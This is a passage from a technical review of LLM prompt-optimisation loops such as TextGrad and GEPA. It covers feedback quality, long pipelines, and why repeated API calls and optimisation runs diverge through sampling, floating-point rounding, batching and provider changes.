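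Claude still got something useful from the examples, even if it mattered surprisingly little whether the answers in the feedback were right. When Claude only rephrased the prompt, without seeing any examples, accuracy did not improve significantly on any dataset. When it was told to improve the prompt, again without examples, accuracy rose on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. The full loop, with examples, did better than this on Multistep Arithmetic, and on Web of Lies when there was no selection.

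### A false instruction that raised accuracy

One prompt for Web of Lies shows how bad feedback can lead to a good result. It came from a variant of the loop in which the evaluator scores each reply from 0 to 100 without access to the true answers. A parallel loop uses the true answers to improve the evaluator's prompt.

The resulting prompt has eight sections. Melcer and colleagues tested each section alone, then removed each one in turn from the full prompt, and found that the third affected accuracy. That section forbids the executor to accept "unknown" too early and includes the false claim that "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". In some puzzles, nobody can work out whether a character is lying. But Claude is usually wrong when it answers "unknown", so discouraging that answer raises its score.

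The researchers traced the instruction back to a round in which the executor had answered "unknown" to all three puzzles. For one puzzle, the evaluator wrote that all three characters were telling the truth, although one character's status could not be determined. The next call produced the advice that such puzzles have definite answers, and the rewrite added this to the prompt. Two rounds later, the warning's label had changed from "IMPORTANT" to "CRITICAL" and "designed" had become "ALWAYS designed". When the evaluator does see the true answers, it has to allow for the cases where "unknown" is correct. The prompts then usually get milder advice, such as to try several approaches first, but Claude still often gives up early.

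Melcer and colleagues think that most gains come from general advice, such as reasoning step by step, avoiding "unknown", and keeping the answer short enough to fit the length limit, and that few come from insight into a particular question. This would explain why wrong answers did so little damage, since a loop can learn that the executor gives up too soon even from a mismarked puzzle.

If a few general instructions account for most of the improvement, a run's success may depend on whether it finds them. The researchers tested this on Web of Lies with 40 new runs without selection and 15 runs with selection for each number of new prompts per round from one to five. Selection brought no significant improvement with one new prompt per round (p = 0.44), when it can only prevent a bad rewrite from replacing the current prompt, but the improvement was significant with five (p = 0.0014). Accuracy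 tended to rise with the number of new prompts, though the correlation was weak. The benefit seems to have come mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt.

All these results come from one model and varied a lot between runs. They also conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose older models kept improving over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that newer models write a fairly complex prompt on the first attempt, which leaves less to add in later rounds.

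### How much the optimiser model needs to see

Other experiments also suggest that feedback can be poor without doing much harm. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) tested a loop for dialogue systems by flipping some of the outside judgements it relied on, and performance held up with as many as 40% reversed. This is a milder test than giving only wrong answers, because most of the judgements were still right and the loop also used comments on individual turns that didn't depend on those judgements.

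In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) varied the examples that the optimiser model reads. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, both answered the questions and rewrote the prompts in a loop similar to GEPA's. The table gives average test accuracy over five datasets.

| What the optimiser model sees besides the prompt and task description | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt, no optimisation | 45.9% |
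| No examples | 50.4% |
| Random mix of successes and failures | 49.6% |
| Failures only | 53.9% |

In all three optimised versions, the program tested new prompts on small groups of examples before considering them further. Working from failures looks best only because of one dataset, LiveBench-Math, where it raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, it averaged 50.4%, against 51.4% without examples. Zhou and Cheng ran each version only once per dataset, so part of any difference may be luck.

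The strength of the optimiser model probably matters too. In *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), an agent tests prompts, analyses the results and edits the text. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the optimiser, the resulting prompt scored 68.5% on HotpotQA when the agent had all its tools. Without the tools for analysing results, the score was 39.3%, no better than without optimisation. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, removing those tools lowered the score much less. A strong model may be able to write suitable instructions for a task without the analysis of failures that a weaker model needs.

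### The chain rule in long pipelines

Most of these experiments pass criticism through only a few calls. A long pipeline is a harder test of the chain rule, because advice for the first component has to pass back through all the later ones.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, lengthened a four-step pipeline for writing programs to as many as 20 steps. The extra steps, such as reformatting the code or adding documentation, did not change what the program does. TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000, roughly doubling with every four steps. Each call kept the earlier comments and added its own, so a one-line correction could be hard to find in pages of text.

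Summarising the feedback, the obvious remedy, removes detail. Advice to fix a particular undefined variable can turn into advice to "improve code quality". With summaries, the share of components that improved after receiving feedback fell from 36% in the four-step pipeline to 5% in the longest one.

Chen and colleagues describe the trade-off with a bound on how much useful information is left after $k$ steps:

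$$I_k\leq\kappa B\alpha^k$$

$B$ is the length of the message in tokens, $\kappa$ is the maximum amount of useful information a token can carry, and $\alpha$, a number below 1, is the share that survives each step. If 80% survives each step, about 11% is left after ten steps, and the message would have to be over nine times as long to compensate. The bound assumes that every step loses at least a fixed share, which may not be true of real pipelines.

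Numerical gradients can also grow or shrink enormously in deep networks, but a tiny gradient is still the correct derivative, apart from rounding errors, and a program can scale it up. If a summary of written criticism leaves out a line number, a program can't recover it from the summary.

Chen and colleagues' method, Textual Equilibrium Propagation, avoids sending criticism through the whole pipeline. Each component first improves using its own critic, then receives small edits aimed at the final task. The share of successful updates fell only from 37% to 33% as the pipeline grew. Local criticism doesn't help much without the second stage, which connects it to the final result. When that stage was removed, the method's F1 score on HotpotQA dropped from 48.7 to 22.3, below the unoptimised system's 33.9.

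Long pipelines also make it harder to tell which component caused an error. In *TextResNet*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that retrieves documents and then answers from them. If the documents are wrong, criticism may lead the answering component to invent a correction. If the documents are right and the answer is wrong, criticism may change a retrieval prompt that was working well. Their method sorts each criticism by whether the fault is local or came from earlier in the pipeline. In one test, they deliberately mismatched the first component's output with the questions, and at the last component the method correctly attributed the fault to the input 96% of the time.

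Both papers report an F1 score of 24.86 for TextGrad on HotpotQA, nine points below the unoptimised system. The papers don't independently confirm each other, because they share authors and have identical figures for TextGrad and the other baselines on every task. Huang and colleagues add that pipeline length isn't the only problem, since their method helped most where a pipeline was long and its components also depended strongly on one another.

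### Which edits help which tasks

If optimisers mostly add general instructions, it matters which instructions help. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, collected nearly 20,000 pairs of consecutive prompts from optimisation runs, each with the change in accuracy between them. Their main analysis uses 2,095 pairs from DSPy. They use the other 17,708, from TextGrad and GEPA, only to check roughly whether the effects go in the same direction.

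GPT-4o rated the prompts on features such as clarity, and a program searched the new text for certain kinds of phrase. Gong and Wen then compared revisions with a given kind of edit to those without it, weighting them so that both groups started from similar prompts. Four associations remained after they corrected for the large number of tests.

| Edit | Task group | Difference in accuracy change, in points |
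|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or redundant material | Sequential reasoning | −6.0 |
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +6.2 |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Maths | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

The negative result for brevity makes sense if short answers leave less room for reasoning. The other rows need more caution. The results for sequential reasoning come from a single dataset, a puzzle about the last letters of words. Gong and Wen use word count as a check on the rating for redundant material, but on this puzzle the two measures have results in opposite directions, and longer prompts went with a 9.7-point better result. The maths effect comes mostly from MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on GSM8K. Average accuracy on the maths tasks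 started at 97%, so an edit could lower it much more than raise it.

The analysis also can't separate the effect of an edit from the reason for making it. An optimiser may add reminders mainly when a prompt is already doing badly. In a small direct experiment with 25 GSM8K questions, Gong and Wen added an instruction to reason step by step and mark the final answer. Accuracy with a small Qwen model rose from 28% to 60%. A well-designed instruction about method and format can therefore help with maths, even though the reminders that optimisers inserted were often associated with lower scores.

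The direction of a true gradient would depend on the task, and steps would raise the loss only occasionally, because of noise or because they were too large. The optimisers instead made similar kinds of edit on very different tasks, and these edits were associated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. The edits seem to reflect the model's general patterns for writing prompts more than a calculation of what each task needs.

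### The loop as a guided search

The main alternative to the gradient hypothesis is that the loop searches among plausible instructions and formats. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt optimisation as a noisy black-box search, in which the program can test a prompt but can't calculate how to improve it. The search is guided because the optimiser model usually sees some of the failures and writes only sensible instructions, which rules out the vast number of possible prompts that are meaningless strings.

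Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of proposing new prompts. The simplest gives a model the current prompt with a summary of its errors and asks for varied improvements. Another combines and mutates earlier prompts. The most elaborate, SAGE, uses several agents that write code to analyse the errors. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts.

| Method | Financial formulas | Financial entities | App tasks |
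|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 67.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| Error summary | 85.5% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Combining and mutating | 85.5% | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| SAGE | 86.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

All three methods gained a lot on the formulas and app tasks, but their scores differed by less than two points on every task. With test sets of 168 to 441 items and three runs per method, these differences could easily be due to chance. Detailed diagnosis apparently added little to a summary of errors. The experiment doesn't show how the methods would do with no information about errors.

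Zhu and colleagues also measured whether prompts with similar meanings have similar accuracy. On the financial entities task, accuracy stays similar across a fairly wide range of meanings. On the other two tasks, the similarity disappears about four times sooner as the meanings diverge, so a modest rewrite can lead to a very different score.

The search account fits the evidence better than the gradient hypothesis, but Zhu and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that Melcer and colleagues established that account. They also attribute the gains partly to selection, which made a significant difference in only two of 36 comparisons between runs with and without it, though these tests were weak. The clearest evidence that extra candidates help comes from a single set of puzzles.

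If written criticism behaves like a gradient, runs that start from the same prompt should change it in roughly the same direction and differ mainly because they draw different examples. Larger minibatches and more accurate feedback should then make their results more similar.

If the loop is a search, the results depend more on which instructions a run happens to find. Suppose that one instruction is worth 20 points, each new prompt has a 5% chance of containing it, and the loop always keeps it once found. A run that tries $m$ prompts finds it with probability

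$$P=1-0.95^m$$

and the standard deviation between runs is $20\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ points. With 10 prompts, 40% of runs succeed and the standard deviation is about 10 points. With 50 prompts, 92% succeed and it is about 5. Trying more prompts would make the results more consistent even if the feedback got no better. On tasks where many different instructions work equally well, runs could end with very different prompts and almost the same accuracy.

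The better results with five candidates per round on Web of Lies fit this model. The 100-round runs don't fit it as well, since they had ten times as many chances to find something useful but gained almost nothing after the first ten rounds. Later rewrites may have removed good instructions that earlier ones had added.

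## Why the same API call can return different text

A single TextGrad run can take more than 4,000 model calls, and any of them might return different text if repeated exactly. Part of this variation is deliberate. The rest comes from rounding on the server and changes the provider makes, and it remains even at temperature 0.

### Random draws

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score called a logit. The software then converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

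$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. To choose a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support system with four possible actions: look up the order (64%), escalate the case (20%), ask for clarification (14%) and deny the request (2%). A draw of 0.50 makes the system look up the order, while a draw of 0.70 makes it escalate.

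A seed fixes the sequence of draws, so the same seed gives the same text as long as the probabilities are also the same. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software skips the draw and takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding. A seed has no effect on it, and it gives the same text if the logits are the same.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

The logits do change, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

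$$(100+0.4)+0.4\;\to\;100+0.4\;\to\;100$$

$$100+(0.4+0.4)\;\to\;100+0.8\;\to\;101$$

Rounding removes each 0.4 in the first line, but the second line adds the two together first, and their sum is large enough to change the result.

Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. The result is 1.0078125 if the two small numbers are added first, and exactly 1 if the 1 comes second. Both orders give the same result in the 32-bit format FP32, which also rounds but with far smaller errors. Computing a logit takes a very large number of such sums, so its last digits depend on the order in which the hardware adds.

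### Why the order depends on other users

The operations that a model needs to produce text almost never depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation that the order of addition differs between identical requests because it depends on how the hardware schedules work across the GPU's many parallel cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, quotes this explanation and rejects it. The post includes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and gets the same bits every time.

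The post attributes the differences to batching instead. A server processes many users' requests together, in a batch. Each core can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy. Adding the partial results afterwards changes the order of addition. A server that received the same set of requests twice would return the same replies, but users don't control what other people send. Running a model privately doesn't avoid the problem, because an optimiser that scores 300 examples in parallel creates its own changing load.

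Besides batch size, results can depend on whether the server processes a long prompt in pieces, reuses stored calculations from an earlier request, or drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, according to *Vosti* (2026). Stored calculations are particularly relevant to prompt optimisation because the loop sends the same system prompt with many different questions. The first call may have to process the whole prompt, while later calls reuse the stored calculations for part of it.

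### How one token changes the rest

A rounding error can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues show two replies generated in BF16 that were identical up to one word. In the first reply, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first and "have" in the second, and the replies continued from different text.

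Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts directly. They ran test questions 50 times alongside randomly chosen other questions, using four models and four types of GPU. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8. The formula for two competing tokens explains why:

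$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

If rounding raises $z_1-z_2$ by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while one of 99% becomes only 99.1%. Most of the probabilities that Fu and colleagues recorded barely changed, but most of them belonged to unlikely tokens that greedy decoding wouldn't have chosen.

Longer replies are more likely to diverge. If each token had an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of changing, two replies of $n$ tokens would match completely with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, that is 90% for 100 tokens and 37% for 1,000. In reality, the risk is concentrated at tokens where the top candidates have nearly equal probabilities.

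Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a small Llama model. Replies to the same request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched again.

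The text can change without changing the final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model the 1,319 GSM8K test problems at three levels of server load, with greedy decoding. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

This variation is small in a score averaged over a thousand questions. It matters more in the calls that generate criticism or a new prompt, because their exact wording becomes input to the next call and the difference can grow over later rounds.

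### Hardware and number formats

Different hardware can also add numbers in a different order. Yuan and colleagues tested small open models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with smaller rounding errors than BF16.

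| Test and number format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 in BF16 | 9.15 | 1.71 | 4.60 | 1.92 |
| AIME 2024 in FP16 | 5.74 | 0 | 6.00 | 1.30 |
| AIME 2024 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 in BF16 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

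The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives rounding errors more chances to change the output. The figure of 9.15 points is probably high. AIME has only 30 problems, and even if the model had a 50% chance of getting each one right, the standard deviation would be about 9.1 points. On MATH500's 500 problems, the spread in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

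FP32 almost eliminated the variation. For the first model in the table, replies diverged on more than 90% of MATH500 problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and replies diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in token probabilities with small batches, while Fu and colleagues saw more with large ones. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware at each batch size, whereas Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and varied the other questions in the batch. Neither result shows that any particular batch size avoids the variation.

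When the temperature is above zero, rounding probably adds little to the variation that sampling causes. At temperature 0.7, with 16 attempts per AIME problem, the first model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. FP32 had removed the variation under greedy decoding, so the remaining 1.2 points most likely come from random sampling, although Yuan and colleagues attribute the spread largely to the number format.

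### Changes on the provider's side

Providers also update their models and the software that runs them. Every call after such a change may behave differently, and averaging over more calls won't correct for it. If the change comes halfway through a run, the loop compares new prompts' scores from the updated system with the current best prompt's stored score from the old one.

Customers have few ways to notice that a provider has changed the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the token probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" over two weeks, and they fluctuated although the request never changed. Providers are likely to send successive requests to different GPUs, so a small shift doesn't prove that the model is new. The model's name may not help either, because an undated name can stay the same when the model behind it changes. When researchers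 called several commercial models in September 2026 for *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), the responses gave the same undated names they had requested, such as "gpt-5.6-luna" and "mistral-large-latest".

Some providers offer dated versions, which identify the model, but providers eventually retire them. According to a copy of Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company scheduled the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4 for retirement in June 2026. Anyone repeating an experiment after that would need a different model and would have to test the old prompts again.

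OpenAI has also provided a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration behind each response. When it introduced the feature, OpenAI (2023) warned that replies could occasionally differ even if the seed, settings and fingerprint matched.

### What a seed and temperature 0 control

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of everything that can affect it. In slightly simplified form,

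$$y=F(x,s;\,M,D;\,B)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model, $D$ the hardware and software it runs on, and $B$ the state of the batch, including other users' requests and any stored calculations. An API customer chooses $x$, can sometimes set $s$, and selects $M$ by name. The provider controls $D$, and $B$ changes from moment to moment.

| Setting | What it fixes | What can still change the text |
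|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | The rule for choosing a token: always the most probable | Anything that alters the probabilities, including load, hardware and model updates |
| Seed sent to the API | The random draws, if the provider supports it | The same, since a draw near a boundary can land on a different token |
| Seed in the optimiser | The program's own choices, such as which examples it draws | Everything the models write |
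| Dated model version | Which model answers | Random draws, load, hardware and serving software |

Providers make only limited promises that setting a seed will make API results repeatable. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide calls results with a seed "(mostly) deterministic". Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, says only that it tries to make responses repeatable, and that a higher limit on reply length generally makes them less so. The seed option may also be being phased out. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the older Chat Completions interface marks the seed as deprecated and that the newer Responses interface, which OpenAI recommends for new projects, doesn't have one.

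Temperature isn't a dependable control either. Anthropic's developer reference gives a default of 1.0 and warns that results won't be fully deterministic even at 0.0. Tests for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with an economics exam, found that OpenAI's reasoning models reject any request that includes a temperature. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature, but the setting has no effect.

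The same request can succeed or fail depending on which service it is sent through. According to an unofficial guide to *Claude Opus 4.7*, the model's API returns an error if a request sets the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, silently ignores the setting for that model. Anthropic hasn't dropped the setting for all its models, since its *Release notes* from November 2026 still discuss non-default temperatures on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

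Software between the user and the provider can also make outputs vary. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in the company's library for building AI agents. The code treated a temperature of 0 as unset, so Claude ran at the default of about 1.0. Because of a bug like this, researchers can report temperature 0 in good faith for experiments that ran at about 1.0.

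### Servers that return the same text every time

Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of the batch by rewriting the three kinds of operation that involve long sums. For one of them, attention, software normally divides a text among however many cores are available, so 1,000 tokens might become four blocks of 250. The new version uses a fixed block size of 256, so the same text always becomes three blocks of 256 and a last block of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

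Deterministic generation was slower. In one test, 1,000 requests to a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes bringing the approach to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed deterministic output to ten that didn't, SGLang had to process all 11 the slow way and produced 415 tokens per second instead of 931.

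The LLM-42 system generates text at full speed and then checks it. Every few dozen tokens, it recalculates the latest ones in a fixed order. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. It checks only requests that need deterministic output. The same 11 requests ran at 911 tokens per second on this system.

Xin and colleagues developed Detent, a faster way to make every request deterministic. Many fast GPU programs already add numbers in a fixed order, but results vary because the server switches between programs depending on the batch. Detent fixes the choice of program in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, whereas the deterministic modes built into two popular servers took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. It also works with sampling, and 512 seeded replies at temperature 1 came out identical when other requests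 shared the server. The guarantee holds only if the model, hardware set-up and settings stay the same, and only the server's operator can provide it.

### Repeatable but not representative

If a server always returned the same text for the same API call, an optimisation run with fixed seeds would end with the same prompt every time. This would make bugs easier to find and let other researchers reproduce a published result exactly, but it wouldn't show whether the result was typical.

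Hu and Tang's eight TREC runs differed widely in how much they gained. Repeating one of them eight times with the same seed on a deterministic server would give the same result every time, even if that run was an unusually lucky one, but other seeds would still lead to other prompts.

Even a perfectly repeatable score depends on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which numbers are added. Xin and colleagues tested Detent on GSM8K with two settings that use different orders, neither of which is more correct. Their Qwen model scored 93.48% with one and 94.16% with the other, a difference of nine questions, which is small enough to be chance.

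Comparing two optimisers on one run each is unreliable even with a deterministic server. Changing a sentence in the evaluator's instructions alters the first criticism and therefore every later prompt, so the difference between the two final scores is still partly due to chance. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs, reported with an average and error bars, when resources allow. They suggest FP32 for a single greedy run, which makes the result easier to reproduce.

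## How far apart repeated runs end, and why

Some differences between API calls grow from round to round, while others disappear, as when two differently worded criticisms lead to the same new rule.

### How one difference leads to others

Suppose two runs start with the same prompt for sorting a bank's customer messages, but the executor misfiles a complaint about a double charge in the first run and a message about a lost card in the second. The first run adds a rule about payments, and the new prompt scores 41 out of 50 on the selection set, one more than the starting prompt, so the program keeps it. The second run adds a rule about lost cards, but the new prompt only ties with the starting prompt, so the program rejects it. In the next round, the first run's executor applies the payments rule too widely and files refund requests as disputed payments, a mistake that the starting prompt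 never caused. The first run's next edit therefore addresses refunds, while the second run is still revising the starting prompt.

This is called path dependence: what a run can do next depends on what has already happened in it. Runs are likely to split even if each decision is fairly stable. If each of 12 decisions has an independent 10% chance of going the other way in the second run, the two runs share the same history with probability

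$$0.9^{12}\approx 0.28$$

The runs have a 47% chance of splitting within the first six decisions, which leaves at least half of each run for them to move further apart. Real decisions are not independent, and some are more stable than others. The wording of a rewrite will almost certainly differ between runs, but a decision to keep a much better prompt will rarely change.

Runs with different histories can still end with similar accuracy. Let $x_t$ be the gap between one run's true accuracy and the average of all runs after round $t$. A simple model is

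$$x_t=\rho\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the new chance difference in that round and $\rho$ is the share of the old gap that carries over. If the new differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, the spread after 12 rounds is 2.3 points with $\rho=0.5$, 6.9 with $\rho=1$ and 13 with $\rho=1.1$. The outcome depends much more on whether later rounds repair earlier accidents than on how noisy each round is.

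Some evidence that differences between runs grow comes from agents that keep notes. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse websites and write down lessons after each task for use in later ones. These agents aren't prompt optimisers, but their notes affect later work much as a rewritten prompt does. GPT-5 Mini attempted 12 groups of tasks three times without notes and three times with each of two note-keeping methods. The standard deviation between runs was higher with notes in 17 of 24 comparisons, and higher by more than half in 11. However, with only three runs on each side, chance alone would produce about seven increases of more than half, which weakens this evidence.

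Averaging the variances over the 12 groups and taking the square root gives a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points without notes, 2.0 with the Agent Workflow Memory method and 2.6 with the ReasoningBank method. The increase with ReasoningBank is probably real, but the smaller increase with Agent Workflow Memory could be chance. Ye and colleagues examined the notes and found a plausible cause of the extra variation. The model that wrote them lacked the information that the agent could only use a browser, so it kept recommending APIs, and the agent carried this useless advice into later tasks.

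### Example order, starting prompt and number of candidates

The order of the examples can matter as well as the choice. WebArena, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues used, lists many of its easier tasks first. The agent without notes succeeded on about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of some later stretches. With the tasks in this order, ReasoningBank raised average success by 1.5 points, which could be chance (p = 0.23). When the researchers shuffled the tasks, it lowered success by 4.5 points. This may be because early failures on hard tasks produce misleading notes, while early successes produce sound ones. Giving the note-writing model more information about the browser, the marking criteria and the results recovered 31% of the loss, so poor information explains only part of the loss.

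There were only two shuffled orders, and ReasoningBank was less sensitive to order on a second benchmark. Prompt optimisers may also be less sensitive, because they can score a new prompt before adopting it, while neither note-keeping method scores a note before saving it. Still, if a run happens to start with unusual failures, its first rules will be based on them.

*Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (Nair, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SWORD, an optimiser designed to predict such things as a customer's star rating. SWORD scores each version on the same 30 training examples and criticises the worst result. This removes the variation caused by drawing examples at random, though a small change in the scores can still change which result is worst. SWORD also changes which agents take part and how they pass work to each other. It proposes new arrangements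 throughout the run because, according to Nair and colleagues, the arrangement that works best with the first, generic prompts may not be the best once the prompts improve.

Repeated runs with the same settings share a starting prompt, but two teams working on the same task will probably start from different ones. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared several optimisers from a deliberately bad starting prompt and from a competent one. On GSM8K, MIPROv2 ended at 37.2% from the bad prompt and 89.4% from the competent one. GEPA's average over seven tasks hardly changed (70.9% from the bad prompt and 71.1% from the competent one), but it did better from the bad prompt on PUPA, a test of answering requests without revealing private information. There it scored 58.8% when it started from an instruction to refuse to answer, and 48.2% when it started from the competent prompt. The competent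 prompt also scored 48.2% without optimisation, so GEPA apparently never replaced it. These are single runs, but the gap is several times GEPA's usual variation on this task. Perhaps the bad prompt produced more obvious failures to learn from.

Adding candidate prompts can increase or decrease the spread between runs. In the earlier model, one instruction is worth 20 points. If each new prompt has only a 1% chance of containing that instruction, few runs with nine prompts find it, and the standard deviation is 5.6 points. It rises to 6.9 with 15 prompts and 9.6 with 100, then falls to 4.3 with 300, when almost every run finds the instruction. Extra candidates raise the average score throughout, but they reduce the spread only after about half the runs find the instruction.

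### Why rewrites may become more alike

Models don't explore all possible rewrites equally. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite change a small program that controlled an agent in a simple grid world, then change the result, and so on for 300 steps. The researchers didn't score the programs, so any pattern came from the rewriting itself. They ran 30 of these chains with each of four instructions and counted how many different programs and program structures appeared. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

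| Instruction to the model | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |

With the first three instructions, new programs became rare after 50 to 100 steps, and the chains mostly went back and forth among old ones. The fourth instruction kept producing new programs, about as many as a conventional method that replaces random parts of the program. These differences were consistent across the 30 chains but hard to predict from the wording. In a wider test of 50 instructions, some that looked similar produced very different amounts of variety.

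Some current models may also repeat themselves much less than others. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, with no repeats. However, Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction in this comparison.

The experiment measured repetition within each chain, not whether different chains reached the same programs. If separate runs drift towards the same few forms, their results should end up closer together. But two runs could also settle into different sets of prompts and stay apart because neither explores further.

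There is a little direct evidence that separate runs can end with the same prompt, or with prompts that mean the same thing. *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) compared GEPA with a modified version, using Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems. With one of the three seeds, both optimisers ended with exactly the same prompt, a short request to work in numbered steps. In another experiment, a small model had to learn to call a taxi-booking function. Five runs produced differently worded prompts with the same meaning, and all scored between 90% and 100% on 20 tasks. The obvious fault to fix was that the model had been setting alarms instead of booking taxis.

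### What repeated runs have shown

The most useful measurements for TextGrad and GEPA come from *PrefPO* by Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026). They ran each optimiser ten times on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. GPT-4o answered the questions, and GPT-5 wrote the criticisms and prompts. Most tasks had 50 training, 100 selection and 100 test examples. The table gives the average test accuracy and the standard deviation across runs.

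| Task | TextGrad average | TextGrad SD | GEPA average | GEPA SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 98.7% | 0.9 | 98.7% | 0.8 |
| Recommending films | 91.5% | 2.1 | 94.8% | 1.9 |
| Judging causes | 73.2% | 4.2 | 77.8% | 2.8 |
| Recognising shapes | 76.5% | 3.9 | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Interpreting pronouns | 78.0% | 4.3 | 69.8% | 9.5 |
| Ordering seven objects | 91.1% | 0.8 | 92.1% | 3.2 |
| Judging claims about sport | 94.6% | 1.4 | 97.3% | 1.2 |
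| Spotting logical fallacies | 89.6% | 1.7 | 91.2% | 2.3 |
| Finding translation errors | 71.5% | 1.9 | 71.4% | 3.8 |

The median spread is 1.9 points for TextGrad and 2.8 for GEPA, but GEPA's results varied far more on pronouns. Evaluation noise accounts for some of any measured spread, but it can't explain GEPA's spread on pronouns. Even if every run had been tested on a new set of 100 pronoun questions, the choice of questions would have produced a standard deviation of only about 4.6 points. The runs probably shared the same questions, because new ones for each run would have given TextGrad a spread of about 2.8 points on ordering objects, and the measured spread was 0.8.

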